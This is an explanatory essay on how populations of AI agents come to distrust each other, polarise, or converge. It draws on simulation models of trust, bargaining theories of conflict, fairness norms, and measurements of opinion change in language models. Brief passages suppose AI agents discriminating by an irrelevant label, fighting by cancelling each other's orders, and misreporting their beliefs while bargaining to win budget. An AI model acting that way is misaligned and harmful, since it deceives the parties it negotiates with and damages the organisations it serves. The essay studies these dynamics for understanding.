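Each agent had two unrelated questions of the same kind, and d was the straight-line distance between two agents' pairs of beliefs. If one agent is at (0.9, 0.2) and another at (0.1, 0.2), they agree completely on the second question but are 0.8 apart, so each discounts the other's evidence on both. With two questions the greatest possible distance is √2, about 1.41, so agents can ignore each other's evidence entirely once m exceeds 1/√2, about 0.71. Having more subjects to compare therefore made division easier than when agents judged each question separately, which required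 m to exceed 1.

In one set of runs, half of the agents began certain of the truth on the first question and the other half began certain of the falsehood. Agents from different halves are always at least 1 apart, so at m = 1 neither half can learn anything from the other about the second question, however much they agree on it. The two halves tended to end up with different beliefs on the second question. Which half held which belief varied from run to run, because the first question had no bearing on the second. The two beliefs also became linked when agents started undecided on both questions, and to a lesser extent when there were three questions. With very strong distrust the link weakened, because the agents split into four groups, one for each combination of answers.

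Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the fixed belief in these runs could instead stand for a party or a race, as long as agents place more trust in those who share it. For AI agents, it could stand for their developer. An agent that keeps one reliability score for each neighbour and uses it on every topic would behave much like the agents in the model, so a disagreement about a drug's safety could lead it to discount the neighbour's reports on stock levels. The result depends on how agents measure the distance between their beliefs, though. If they judged each other by the question on which they agreed most, each new topic would give them another chance to find common ground.

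### When agents learn whom to trust

In these models, an agent doesn't remember how a source has behaved. Each time, it decides how much to discount the source based on the current gap between their beliefs. An agent with a memory can do better or worse, depending on what it checks its sources against.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of learning trust. *Outcome-based* updating compares a source's reports with what turned out to be true, as when a clinic checks a pregnancy test against later births. *Belief-based* updating compares them with what the agent already believes, which is often all it has to go on. They studied a belief-based rule from the philosopher Erik Olsson. Let P be the agent's belief in a claim and t its average estimate of how often the source is right. After the source affirms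 the claim:

- new P = t × P / (t × P + (1 − t) × (1 − P))

The agent revises its estimate of the source in the same step, raising t when the report fits what the agent believed and lowering t when it doesn't.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a drug is safe and thinks that a source is right about two-thirds of the time, with the broad spread of uncertainty that von Sydow and colleagues used. The source says three times that the drug is unsafe:

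| | Belief that the drug is safe | Estimate of how often the source is right |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.950 | 0.67 |
| After the first denial | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| After the second | 0.896 | 0.43 |
| After the third | 0.919 | lower still |

The first two denials lower the agent's confidence in the drug. By then the agent thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so the third denial raises its confidence.

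This reversal happens because the agent stores its belief and its trust as separate numbers, without tracking that both rest on the same reports. A full Bayesian with the same starting assumptions would take into account that if the drug is unsafe, the source has been right every time, so its belief would fall steadily, to 0.905, 0.864 and 0.826. Partly for this reason, von Sydow and colleagues call agents that use Olsson's rule naive Bayesians. The simplification matters for AI agents because software that stores a belief in one field and a reliability score in another makes it too.

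In their simulations, 50 agents on a network investigated a true claim, using data that were right 66% of the time. Agents who talked to each other and updated their trust moved towards the truth fastest at first. Agents who talked but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some groups that updated their trust had split into stable opposing camps, each of which could treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. Isolated agents with fixed trust were slow but would eventually have reached the truth, because they had no feedback between trust and belief to keep them from it.

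A small bias can be enough to start the loop. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, the economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) studied agents who never learn the true answers, so they judge each source by how well it matches their own reasoning. The agents know that their reasoning is noisy but wrongly assume that it is unbiased. Suppose an agent's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth. Even a perfect source would then have a correlation of only 0.2 with that reasoning, so the agent treats a weak match as a sign of accuracy. If a worthless source shares the agent's bias and this gives them a correlation of 0.1, the agent will conclude that the source's correlation with the truth is 0.5. Agents with opposite biases can end up trusting unreliable allies more than accurate neutral sources. Seeing a wide range of sources need not help, because the agents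 judge all of them by the same biased reasoning. But disagreement was generally small when the agents' only source was an unbiased one that they all shared.

### Opinion and trust in one learning rule

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) combines these elements in one model. Each agent uses a rule derived from Bayesian statistics to learn about both the issues and every other agent from the same messages.

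A list of numbers x represents an issue, such as whether a drug is safe. The list could be a language model's internal encoding of the question. An agent has a list of *opinion weights* w of the same length. It multiplies each number in x by the matching weight and adds up the results, and its opinion is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The agent also stores a *distrust value* μ for every other agent, which is positive if it expects that agent's statements to mislead and negative if it expects them to inform. It also tracks its uncertainty about its weights (C) and about each distrust value (V).

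At each step, the simulation picks a speaker, a listener and an issue at random. The speaker states its opinion s, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Everything the listener learns depends on two numbers:

- the opinion field, h_w = s × (w · x) / √(1 + x · Cx)
- the distrust field, h_μ = μ / √(1 + V)

The opinion field is positive if the listener agrees with the statement and negative if it disagrees, and its size reflects how sure the listener is. The distrust field is positive if the listener distrusts the speaker. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Then Φ(h_w) is the chance the listener gives, on its own view of the issue, that the statement is correct, and Φ(h_μ) is the chance it gives that the speaker has things backwards. The *evidence term* Z is how strongly the listener expected to hear this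 statement:

- Z = Φ(h_w) + Φ(h_μ) − 2 × Φ(h_w) × Φ(h_μ)

Z is small when the listener disagrees with a speaker it trusts or agrees with one it distrusts, because both are surprising. The listener adjusts its opinion and its distrust so that the statement becomes less surprising. With g as the bell-shaped normal density, the sizes of the two adjustments depend on:

- the opinion factor, F_w = (1 − 2Φ(h_μ)) × g(h_w) / Z
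- the distrust factor, F_μ = (1 − 2Φ(h_w)) × g(h_μ) / Z

The new values are then:

- new w = w + s × F_w × Cx / √(1 + x · Cx)
- new μ = μ + F_μ × V / √(1 + V)

A positive opinion factor moves the listener towards the statement, and a negative one moves the listener away from it. A positive distrust factor makes the listener more distrustful. Because the formulas include C and V, an agent changes less as it becomes more certain.

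Take a listener who is confident that the drug is safe and hears a mildly distrusted speaker call it unsafe, so that h_w is −2 and h_μ is 0.5. Then Φ(−2) is 0.023, Φ(0.5) is 0.691 and Z is 0.683. The factors are:

- F_w = (1 − 1.383) × 0.054 / 0.683 = −0.03
- F_μ = (1 − 0.046) × 0.352 / 0.683 = +0.49

The listener's distrust grows, and its opinion moves slightly *away* from what the speaker said. The same formulas give very different results in other situations:

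| What the listener hears | h_w | h_μ | Opinion factor | Distrust factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mildly distrusted speaker contradicts a firm opinion | −2 | 0.5 | −0.03 | +0.49 |
| The same speaker supports a firm opinion | +2 | 0.5 | −0.07 | −1.06 |
| A mildly trusted speaker contradicts a firm opinion | −2 | −0.5 | +0.07 | +1.06 |
| A strongly trusted speaker contradicts a weak opinion | −0.5 | −2 | +1.06 | +0.07 |
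| A strongly distrusted speaker supports a weak opinion | +0.5 | +2 | −1.06 | −0.07 |

The listener can change both its opinion and its view of the speaker, and it changes more the one it is less sure of. A listener with a firm opinion keeps it and thinks less of the speaker, while a listener with a weak opinion adopts the view of a speaker with a strong reputation. In the last row, the listener starts to give up its own view because a speaker it strongly distrusts shares it.

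Trust can also recover. If the listener's uncertainty V starts at 1, as it does in the simulations, one confident disagreement raises the probability the listener assigns to the speaker having things backwards from 0.69 to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.84. If the speaker had agreed the first time, the probability would have fallen to 0.49. Two agents who discuss many issues and agree on some of them therefore keep rebuilding trust, which agents who disagree on everything cannot do.

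### How the population divides

Caticha and colleagues simulated 100 agents discussing five issues, with random opinions and random distrust at the start. Each agent listened to every other agent about 500 times. With no group bias, the population split into two camps, and only chance differences at the start determined who joined which. Members of each camp agreed with and trusted one another and distrusted the other camp. In eight further runs with 400 agents, most pairs of agents started with unrelated opinions. By the end, pairs either agreed and trusted each other or disagreed and distrusted each other, with nearly all trust values at one extreme or the other.

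These agents had no outside evidence to correct them, because the model contains no tests or true answers. But O'Connor and Weatherall's agents had access to the truth and still divided, so the lack of a fact to check can't be the whole explanation. The initial distrust matters more. Using an earlier version of the model, Alves and Caticha (2021) found in *Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks* that a population typically reaches consensus when all its members start out trusting one another. Caticha and colleagues also got consensus when enough agents perceived every message as closer to their own view than it was. Developers can control how much a new agent trusts its neighbours, although an agent that trusts everyone is easy to deceive.

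The number of issues also affects how a population divides. With few issues, Alves and Caticha's agents first split over whom they trusted, and then their opinions split too. With many issues, opinions split first and distrust followed, and both took longer. Such a population had no clear camps for long periods, because trust was inconsistent in many groups of three agents. For example, two agents might distrust each other but both trust a third.

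Caticha and colleagues then gave every agent one of two labels, A or B, which had nothing to do with the issues. A biased listener added a number b to its opinion field when the speaker shared its label, and subtracted b when the speaker did not. Suppose b is 1 and the listener has no view yet about the speaker's reliability. If the speaker mildly contradicts it (h_w = −0.5), the distrust factor would normally be +0.31. A shared label turns this into perceived agreement (h_w = +0.5), and the factor becomes −0.31. The listener now trusts the speaker more after being contradicted. The population ended up in one of four states, depending on b and on how many agents were biased:

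| State | When it appears | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated favouritism towards the other label | Many agents favour the other label | They tend to distrust their own label and trust the other, and no consistent camps form |
| Polarisation without discrimination | Bias is absent, weak or rare | Two camps form, unrelated to the labels |
| Discrimination with aligned opinions | Many agents favour their own label | The labels become the boundary between the camps, in both trust and opinion |
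| Discrimination without aligned opinions | Bias is strong, but many agents have none | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |

In the third state, an irrelevant label has come to divide the agents on every issue, and their real disagreement now gives them a further reason for distrust. In the fourth state, the unbiased agents keep up a division of opinion unrelated to the labels, and the biased agents distrust the other label even though the two labeled groups' views do not differ systematically. Other experiments have measured whether actual language models have such a bias.

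Caticha and colleagues tested whether the fourth state was just a stage on the way to the third by running twelve populations of 40 agents for up to a million interactions per pair. The average correlation between label and opinion rose only from 0.033 to 0.034, whereas it was about 0.6 in the third state. The agents might simply have become too certain to change. But the state also persisted when the researchers disturbed the opinions by 1%, and when they reset the agents' uncertainty about their opinions to its starting level. This makes that explanation less likely, though the reset didn't cover the agents' uncertainty about whom to trust. The test also shows only that the state lasts within the model, where nobody joins, leaves or receives news from outside.

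### Why a good rule for one learner can divide many

The learning rule is optimal for a single student who learns from a single teacher through a noisy channel. The teacher's answers follow a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the student, so a match between the student's answers and the teacher's is some evidence that the channel is clear. In a population, every teacher is also a student, so whether two agents agree depends partly on whom they trusted earlier. They may agree because one has already learned from the other, or because both have learned from the same third agent, and they then count this agreement as evidence of each other's reliability. They may likewise disagree because each has been learning the reverse of what the other says.

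Caticha and colleagues conclude that examining agents one at a time isn't enough to predict which state a population will enter. An examination could measure b in each agent, but the outcome also depends on how many agents have the bias and on what they discuss. They also report that a much simpler rule, under which agents learn by plain association without these adjustments, does not produce discrimination. The division therefore comes from a feature designed to protect the learner from bad sources, rather than from crude learning.

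### Do language models revise trust in the same way?

Each simulated agent is a single layer of adjustable weights with a table of distrust values, not a language model. It can't ask for reasons, notice a pattern in its own behaviour or decide to start again. Caticha and colleagues therefore tested whether one language model, gpt-5.6-luna, changes its opinions and trust in roughly the way the two factors predict.

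In the opinion test, the model played an analyst in an invented archive and had to decide, for example, which of two canal locks opened first. Six records pointed one way or the other. The prompt said how many of the last 20 such questions a second analyst had answered correctly. The researchers added contrary records until the model changed its answer, first without the second analyst's opinion and then with it. The difference in the number of records needed showed how far the opinion had moved the model. Across 550 measurements, the model moved in the predicted direction 94.7% of the time, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the opinion factor.

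The trust test used questions without a settled answer, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The prompt gave the model an opinion it had stated earlier, told it to hold this opinion firmly or tentatively, and listed another agent's statements from previous discussions. The model estimated the chance that the other agent's judgement was sound, before and after a new message from that agent. Over 712 measurements, trust changed in the predicted direction 86.0% of the time, and the correlation with the distrust factor was 0.85. In the formula, the direction depends only on whether the speaker agrees with the listener, so the 86.0% mostly means that the model rated the other agent's judgement higher after agreement and lower after disagreement, on questions where neither side could be shown to be right.

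These results make the mechanism more plausible for language models, but each test covered a different half of the loop. In the opinion test, distrust came from a stated record of right and wrong answers. If an analyst has been wrong on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions, betting against that analyst is sound reasoning, and it is outcome-based trust in von Sydow and colleagues' sense. In the trust test, distrust came from disagreement alone, but the researchers didn't check whether the model then ignored the other agent's evidence or took it as support for the opposite conclusion. They also tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting and in scripted exchanges, and they fitted the overall size of the changes to the data in each test. To complete the loop, a model would have to lose trust in an agent purely because they disagreed, and then discount good evidence from that agent on a question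 of fact. Caticha and colleagues leave testing whole populations of language models to future work.

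## When does a disagreement about facts become a conflict?

Two AI agents that advise separate hospitals on drugs could distrust each other for years without getting in each other's way. They would fight only if they wanted the same thing, such as money from a joint budget, and had some way to get more of it by leaving each other with less. Even then, both would have a reason to settle, because a settlement would spare them the losses of fighting.

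Suppose the two hospitals merge their pharmacies. Agent A wants to spend the joint budget on the drug. Agent B thinks the drug is unsafe and wants to buy an older medicine instead. They can divide the budget in any way they both accept. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the hospital board, which holds a long review and gives the whole budget to one of them. The review costs each side the equivalent of a tenth of the budget in staff time and delayed orders.

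### Why costly conflict needs explaining

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states that know fighting will bring losses to both sides don't agree beforehand on a result like the one they expect, and avoid those losses. The question applies equally to these agents. A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can exist even when no authority stops them from fighting and each expects to gain more than it loses, so neither fact is enough to explain why they fight.

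In one of Fearon's examples, two parties are dividing $100. Instead of agreeing on a split, they can pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split between $31 and $69 leaves both better off. If each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split of $100 gives both $80.

To state this generally, let the whole prize be 1. A thinks it would win a fight with probability p, at a cost of c_A. B thinks that B would win with probability r, at a cost of c_B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake:

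- A accepts any share of at least p − c_A
- B accepts any share of at least r − c_B
- no peaceful split exists if (p − c_A) + (r − c_B) > 1

The true chances of winning must add up to 1, so p + r − 1 measures how overconfident the two sides are between them. A peaceful split is impossible when this overconfidence is greater than their combined costs:

| A's and B's estimates of their own chances | Cost to each | Smallest shares they accept | Total | Is a split possible? |
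|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes, if A gets between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes, if A gets between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.50 | 1.01 | No |

A disagreement about facts makes a split impossible only when it leads the agents to disagree about who would win. The condition doesn't include the drug's safety, so A and B can disagree completely about the drug and still settle, provided they both expect the board to favour A seven times out of ten. They can also agree that the drug is safe and still end up in a review if each thinks the board prefers its own plan.

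The last row of the table matters for software because agents that fight by cancelling each other's orders may lose almost nothing in each round. Even a slight difference in their estimates can then rule out any split that both would accept. Because each round does so little damage, the agents also have less reason to stop fighting.

Recognising that they can't both be right may not be enough for the agents to avoid the review. Fearon argues that rational parties know there is only one true chance of victory, and therefore know that some split would suit them both. But the agents may not be able to find that split. In the first row, A thinks the acceptable splits give A between 0.6 and 0.8 of the budget. B puts A's chance of winning at 0.4, so B thinks the acceptable splits give A between 0.3 and 0.5. Both know that a deal is possible, but the ranges in which they look for it don't overlap.

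A budget is easy to divide. When something is hard to divide, Fearon suggests side payments, taking turns or drawing lots, and he cites Mafia families who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He therefore doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars.

### Can both sides reasonably expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*. Fearon lists three ways it could arise. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analysts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, or each side may know something the other doesn't. He counts only the last as fully rational, because he accepts Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Private information doesn't fully explain war, though,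 since the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word.

The drug agents don't fit this account well, because they differed in their assumptions, not their information. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled parties of this kind. In their model, two nations have different priors about which would win a war fought to the end, and they bargain while the fighting shifts the balance between them. Later disputes between the nations were less likely to turn into armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. If they did fight again, the new war was likely to be shorter the longer and costlier the earlier one had been.

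One would expect this pattern if fighting teaches the parties what further fighting would bring. Conflicts caused by different estimates of strength should then tend to end on their own. Among AI agents, this depends on whether the agents remember what they learned. If someone clears an agent's memory after each review, it will enter the next one as confident as before.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam had explained very little, because saying that nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to. Fey and Ramsay also showed that the beliefs of agents with a common prior can diverge after they learn the same fact, if each already had different private information. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that different priors were useful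 for studying how rational actors who disagree might settle during a war. The objection has less force for language models, because researchers can often trace a difference in assumptions to training or a prompt.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) went on to make the stronger claim that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational parties with a common prior. They introduce it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

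A 4 beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two, so Alice might think it is good enough to play. But Bob reasons the same way, so he will agree only if he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, and she should refuse. Bob should refuse with a 4 too, so anyone who agrees to play has a 5 or a 6. Now a 5 can at best tie, so they should both refuse with a 5 as well. If they play only with a 6, they will tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays.

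Their general proof uses the same kind of addition as the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose there are some situations in which both sides choose to fight, and that both know when they are in one. Averaged over those situations:

- A's chance of winning ≥ A's share in a settlement + A's cost
- B's chance of winning ≥ B's share in a settlement + B's cost

With a common prior, the two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the lines gives 1 ≥ 1 + both costs, which is impossible if fighting costs anything. Fey and Ramsay proved that this result still holds for parties who ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies.

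The argument can fail when agents have different priors, as Fey and Ramsay concede. Alice learns something from Bob's willingness to play because his willingness depends on what he rolled. When agent B insists on a review, A should likewise ask what B knows. But if A thinks B is confident only because its developer trained it to trust certain sources, A learns nothing new about the board from B's insistence and stays at 0.7. Fey and Ramsay also proved that any game between perfect reasoners with different priors is equivalent to one between agents who share a prior and process information imperfectly. So for predicting whether two language models will fight, it doesn't matter which description fits them.

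The theorem also assumes that either side can stop the fight at any moment by choosing to settle. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject this assumption because it lets one side impose peace terms on another that would rather fight. In their model, one side, A, makes a single final offer to the other, B. Suppose each side's cost of fighting is 0.1, and B's chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.3. Only B knows which, and A considers them equally likely. An offer of 0.6 would satisfy B in either case and leave A with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 would satisfy only a weak B. A would get 0.8 if B is weak and a fight worth 0.2 if B is strong, for an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer, which leads to a fight half the time.

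Fey and Ramsay had already considered a model of this kind. They point out that once B rejects the low offer, A knows that B is strong and A would rather settle, but the rules of the game don't allow another offer. That limit is realistic for some AI deployments and not for others. An agent that can reopen talks at any time comes close to meeting the assumptions of their theorem, while one whose instructions fix a final offer is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model.

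### Turning a disagreement into a bet

The condition for conflict applies only to fixed splits, but agents who disagree about what will happen can also make a deal that depends on what happens. Suppose A and B both expect the board to follow whatever a short audit of patient records shows, and they disagree only about what it will show. They could agree to let the audit decide who gets the budget. If the audit costs almost nothing, A values this deal at 0.7 and B values it at 0.6. Both prefer it to the review, which A values at 0.6 and B at 0.5, because the review is a bet on the same question but costs more to settle.

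*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what follows when two parties build a machine to act for them both. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. By their own estimates, both do better than with an even split if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

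Critch proved that this holds generally. Call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. A Pareto optimal machine has to give each party's goals a weight, and to change the weights as observations come in:

- new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to the observation

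Suppose the weights start equal, and the machine observes something to which one party gave probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so after rescaling the weights are 80 to 20. A second observation of the same kind makes them about 94 to 6. This is Bayes' rule applied to influence, so the party whose beliefs predict better gets more of what it wants, as well as more say over what the machine expects.

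The parties accept this shift in weights in advance because each expects to be the better predictor. Each would give up influence in futures it considers unlikely for more influence in futures it considers likely, and fixed weights would rule out that bet. Harsanyi's older method, which maximises a fixed weighted sum of everyone's interests, is the special case in which all parties share the same beliefs, as *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also notes. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent with shifting weights and observed it settling such bets in a small simulated environment.

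### Where betting fails

Bets can help settle a disagreement only if the parties predict something observable differently. If two agents disagree about whether a drug is safe but make the same forecasts, bets can't shift the weight given to each agent's view, so a 50-50 split stays 50-50. A claim about harm that would appear only after twenty years is testable in principle, but the result would come too late to help decide how to divide this year's budget.

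The parties also need a judge they both accept. Without one, the results can be odd, as the original drug agents show. Before the health body warned that the drug was unsafe, the trusting agent assigned that warning a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.109. The distrustful agent, which expected false alarms, assigned it 0.99 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.991. If the two had started with equal weights in a joint policy, the warning would have shifted the weights to about 90 to 10 in favour of the distrustful agent, which still thinks the drug is safe.

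Nothing is wrong with this by the agents' own standards, since both would have agreed to the terms beforehand. But the bet was about what the health body would publish, so it doesn't settle whether the drug is safe. It also gives anyone who can influence the health body a way to gain control of the budget. To bet on the drug's safety itself, the agents would need a source they both trust on that subject, and they don't have one.

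Someone also has to hold the losing party to the deal, because a party whose weight has fallen to 6% may do better by leaving and running its own machine. Fearon counts this problem among his main explanations of war. Two sides can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Critch acknowledges that his theorem ignores what each party could get on its own. Under his definition, a machine that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal. He also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned all they want to from each other.

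Earlier commitments can prevent a bet. If a deployer has instructed an agent never to give up an order, the agent can't stake the order on the result of an audit, however confident it is. People who have publicly committed to rival AI advisers might be just as unable to accept such a bet.

Disputes about what counts as evidence are the hardest to turn into bets. Suppose one agent accepts only randomised trials, while the other gives great weight to doctors' reports of individual patients. Either could propose a test, but they would judge its result by the standards they disagree about. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called such disputes *deep disagreements*. He thought argument works only when the parties share background beliefs and procedures, and that without these they have no rational way to persuade each other.

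Such a disagreement might never end, but it doesn't have to become a conflict. The two agents can still split the budget if they have similar expectations of what the board would do. They can also take turns or toss a coin without sharing a standard of medical evidence. Conflict is more likely when their standards also shape how each agent judges its chances with the board, for instance because each believes any competent board would reason as it does.

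### When the agents disagree about what is fair

Agents can agree on every fact and every probability and still fail to reach a deal. Suppose two agents share a computer for 100 hours. A could use all of the hours and B could use at most 50. Each hour is worth the same to whoever uses it, and without an agreement neither gets any. Economists have proposed several rules for dividing things fairly, and two of the best known give different answers here:

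- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. It gives each agent 50 hours, because 50 × 50 is larger than the product of any other possible split.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have had. A gets about 67 hours and B about 33, which is two-thirds of each agent's maximum.

If A insists on 67 hours and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that each may then see the other's offer as exploitation, even though both can see all the payoffs. B would be better off with 33 hours than with none. But an agent that accepts any offer will be offered very little, so B's developer may have had good reason to train it to refuse.

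Neither more evidence nor a bet can settle this dispute, because the agents predict the same things. Critch's method can't settle it either, because its weights stay fixed when the agents share beliefs. The agents would have to agree on what those weights should be, which is the same question of fairness.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) represents each norm of fairness as a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs. Disagreement about norms becomes a serious obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems, where the parties' positions differ, as A's and B's do. It does not arise when the parties want the same outcome, or in simple dilemmas where the cooperative action is obvious. In several simulated environments, learned policies that could follow only one norm had difficulty bargaining with each other. *Norm-adaptive* policies,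 which can follow different norms depending on the circumstances, did better.

A developer can therefore reduce these conflicts without making all agents share one idea of fairness. But if an agent adapts to any norm, others can exploit it by claiming whichever norm favours them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* calls for agents that can resist exploitation without letting cooperation break down whenever ideas of fairness differ, and that balance is hard to strike in advance.

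Outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether a dispute is about beliefs or values. Critch notes that parties bargaining over a shared machine may have reasons to misreport what they believe. B might claim that the drug is dangerous when it really wants the money for something else. Offering B a bet partly tests the claim, because an agent that believes what it says should be willing to accept favourable odds on it. A refusal is harder to interpret, since B may be bluffing or may only distrust whoever judges the bet.

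## Do populations of language-model agents converge or divide?

Two agents keep disagreeing only if neither persuades the other. In the simulations of distrust, researchers chose the equations that set how far an agent's opinion moves. To learn whether language models divide in the same way, they have to measure how a model responds when other agents disagree with it. Four older models of how opinions spread help interpret the results.

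### Four models of opinion change

In this example, opinions run from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that a drug is safe. Agent A starts at 20 and agent B at 80. An agent's *coupling*, written γ, is how far it moves its stated opinion towards that of a neighbour or group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

In the *DeGroot* model, which dates from 1974, agents repeatedly average their current opinion with their neighbours':

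- new opinion = (1 − γ) × current opinion + γ × average of neighbours' opinions

With a coupling of 0.15, A moves to 29 in the first round and B to 71. The gap between them shrinks by 30% each round and is below 2 points after ten. Weaker coupling slows convergence, but the agents still reach consensus as long as the network connects them all.

The *Friedkin–Johnsen* model of 1990 puts the agent's first opinion in place of its current one:

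- new opinion = (1 − γ) × first opinion + γ × average of neighbours' opinions

Every round now pulls A back towards 20 and B back towards 80. The gap between them settles at 60 × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ), which is 44 points when the coupling γ is 0.15 and 24 points when it is 0.43.

In *bounded confidence* models, agents average only with neighbours whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of their own, so a few moderates can determine whether a population splits. If that distance is 50, A and B ignore each other and stay 60 points apart. If a third agent, C, holds an opinion of 50, both A and B average with it. With a coupling of 0.15, A and B come within range of each other after two rounds and can then converge.

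In *signed influence* models, agents move towards allies and away from opponents. If there are two equal communities, the gap between their average opinions is multiplied each round by:

- growth factor = 1 + 2 × γ × β × s

Here s is the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to the other community. β is positive if the agent moves away from those neighbours, zero if it ignores them, and negative if it moves towards them. With γ at 0.4 and s at 0.25, a β of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.1, so a gap of 60 points grows to 66 in one round and spans the whole scale after six. A β of −0.5 gives a factor of 0.9, so the gap shrinks by a tenth each round.

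Of the four models, only signed influence can push the most distant opinions further apart, because the other three average opinions, and an average can't be more extreme than the opinions that go into it. Friedkin–Johnsen agents and bounded-confidence agents can keep a disagreement going but can't widen it beyond where it began. So it matters a great deal whether language models ever show *backfire*, which is movement away from an opponent's position.

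### How far frontier models move

In the June preprint *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) directly measured coupling, which is how much a model's opinion shifts when its neighbour's opinion changes. Yang gave a model an opinion, showed it a neighbour's opinion as a number, and asked for an updated opinion, then repeated this with different numbers for the neighbour. If raising the neighbour's opinion by 40 points raises the model's answer by 6, the coupling is 0.15.

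Coupling ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the differences between the five models were much larger than the measurement error. Rewording the prompt or replacing the neighbour with an impersonal number made no real difference. DeepSeek's coupling, for example, was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with a number. The models seem to treat a neighbour's opinion as one more piece of evidence rather than as social pressure.

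To test for backfire, Yang gave each model a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. All five models either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept their own, so β was never positive.

Yang then set up networks of two communities, one starting with low opinion scores and the other with high ones. Agents without special instructions closed roughly half of the gap, leaving 38% to 55% of it. When the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, or favour evidence for what they already believed, the final gap was 102% to 109% of the starting gap. The instruction mainly stopped the agents from converging, much as bounded confidence would. Yang describes this result as induced polarisation, although the gap hardly grew.

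### Meetings in ordinary language

Deployed agents usually write to each other instead of exchanging numbers. Yang therefore also ran meetings in which six agents on the same model argued in text for four rounds, with five meetings for each model. Two models converged and three did not:

| Model | Coupling to one neighbour's number | Pull of a group arguing in text | Final spread of opinions, in points |
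|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | between 59 and 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | between 59 and 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | between 59 and 76 |

The two models that changed their opinions least in response to a single neighbour were the ones that reached agreement in a group. Their agents also ended closer together than those of the other three models when Yang used ten agents, uneven starting opinions or fewer links. But they converged more slowly with fewer links. When each agent had only two neighbours, the Claude and GPT agents were still about 35 points apart after four rounds.

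Yang repeated the measurements on eleven models that anyone can download. Across all sixteen models, those with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70). Mixtral-8x22B had a strong pull in the test but did not converge in the meetings.

None of the first three models of opinion change fits these results well. In each of them, an agent that responds to one neighbour must respond at least as much to five neighbours who agree. DeepSeek's coupling to a single written argument was 0.27, yet a group arguing in text barely moved it. Yang suggests that language models may consider whether the other speakers agree among themselves. The evidence for the reversal across language models is weaker than the table suggests. Over 15 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of coupling was only −0.48, and chance would produce a correlation that strong about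 7% of the time.

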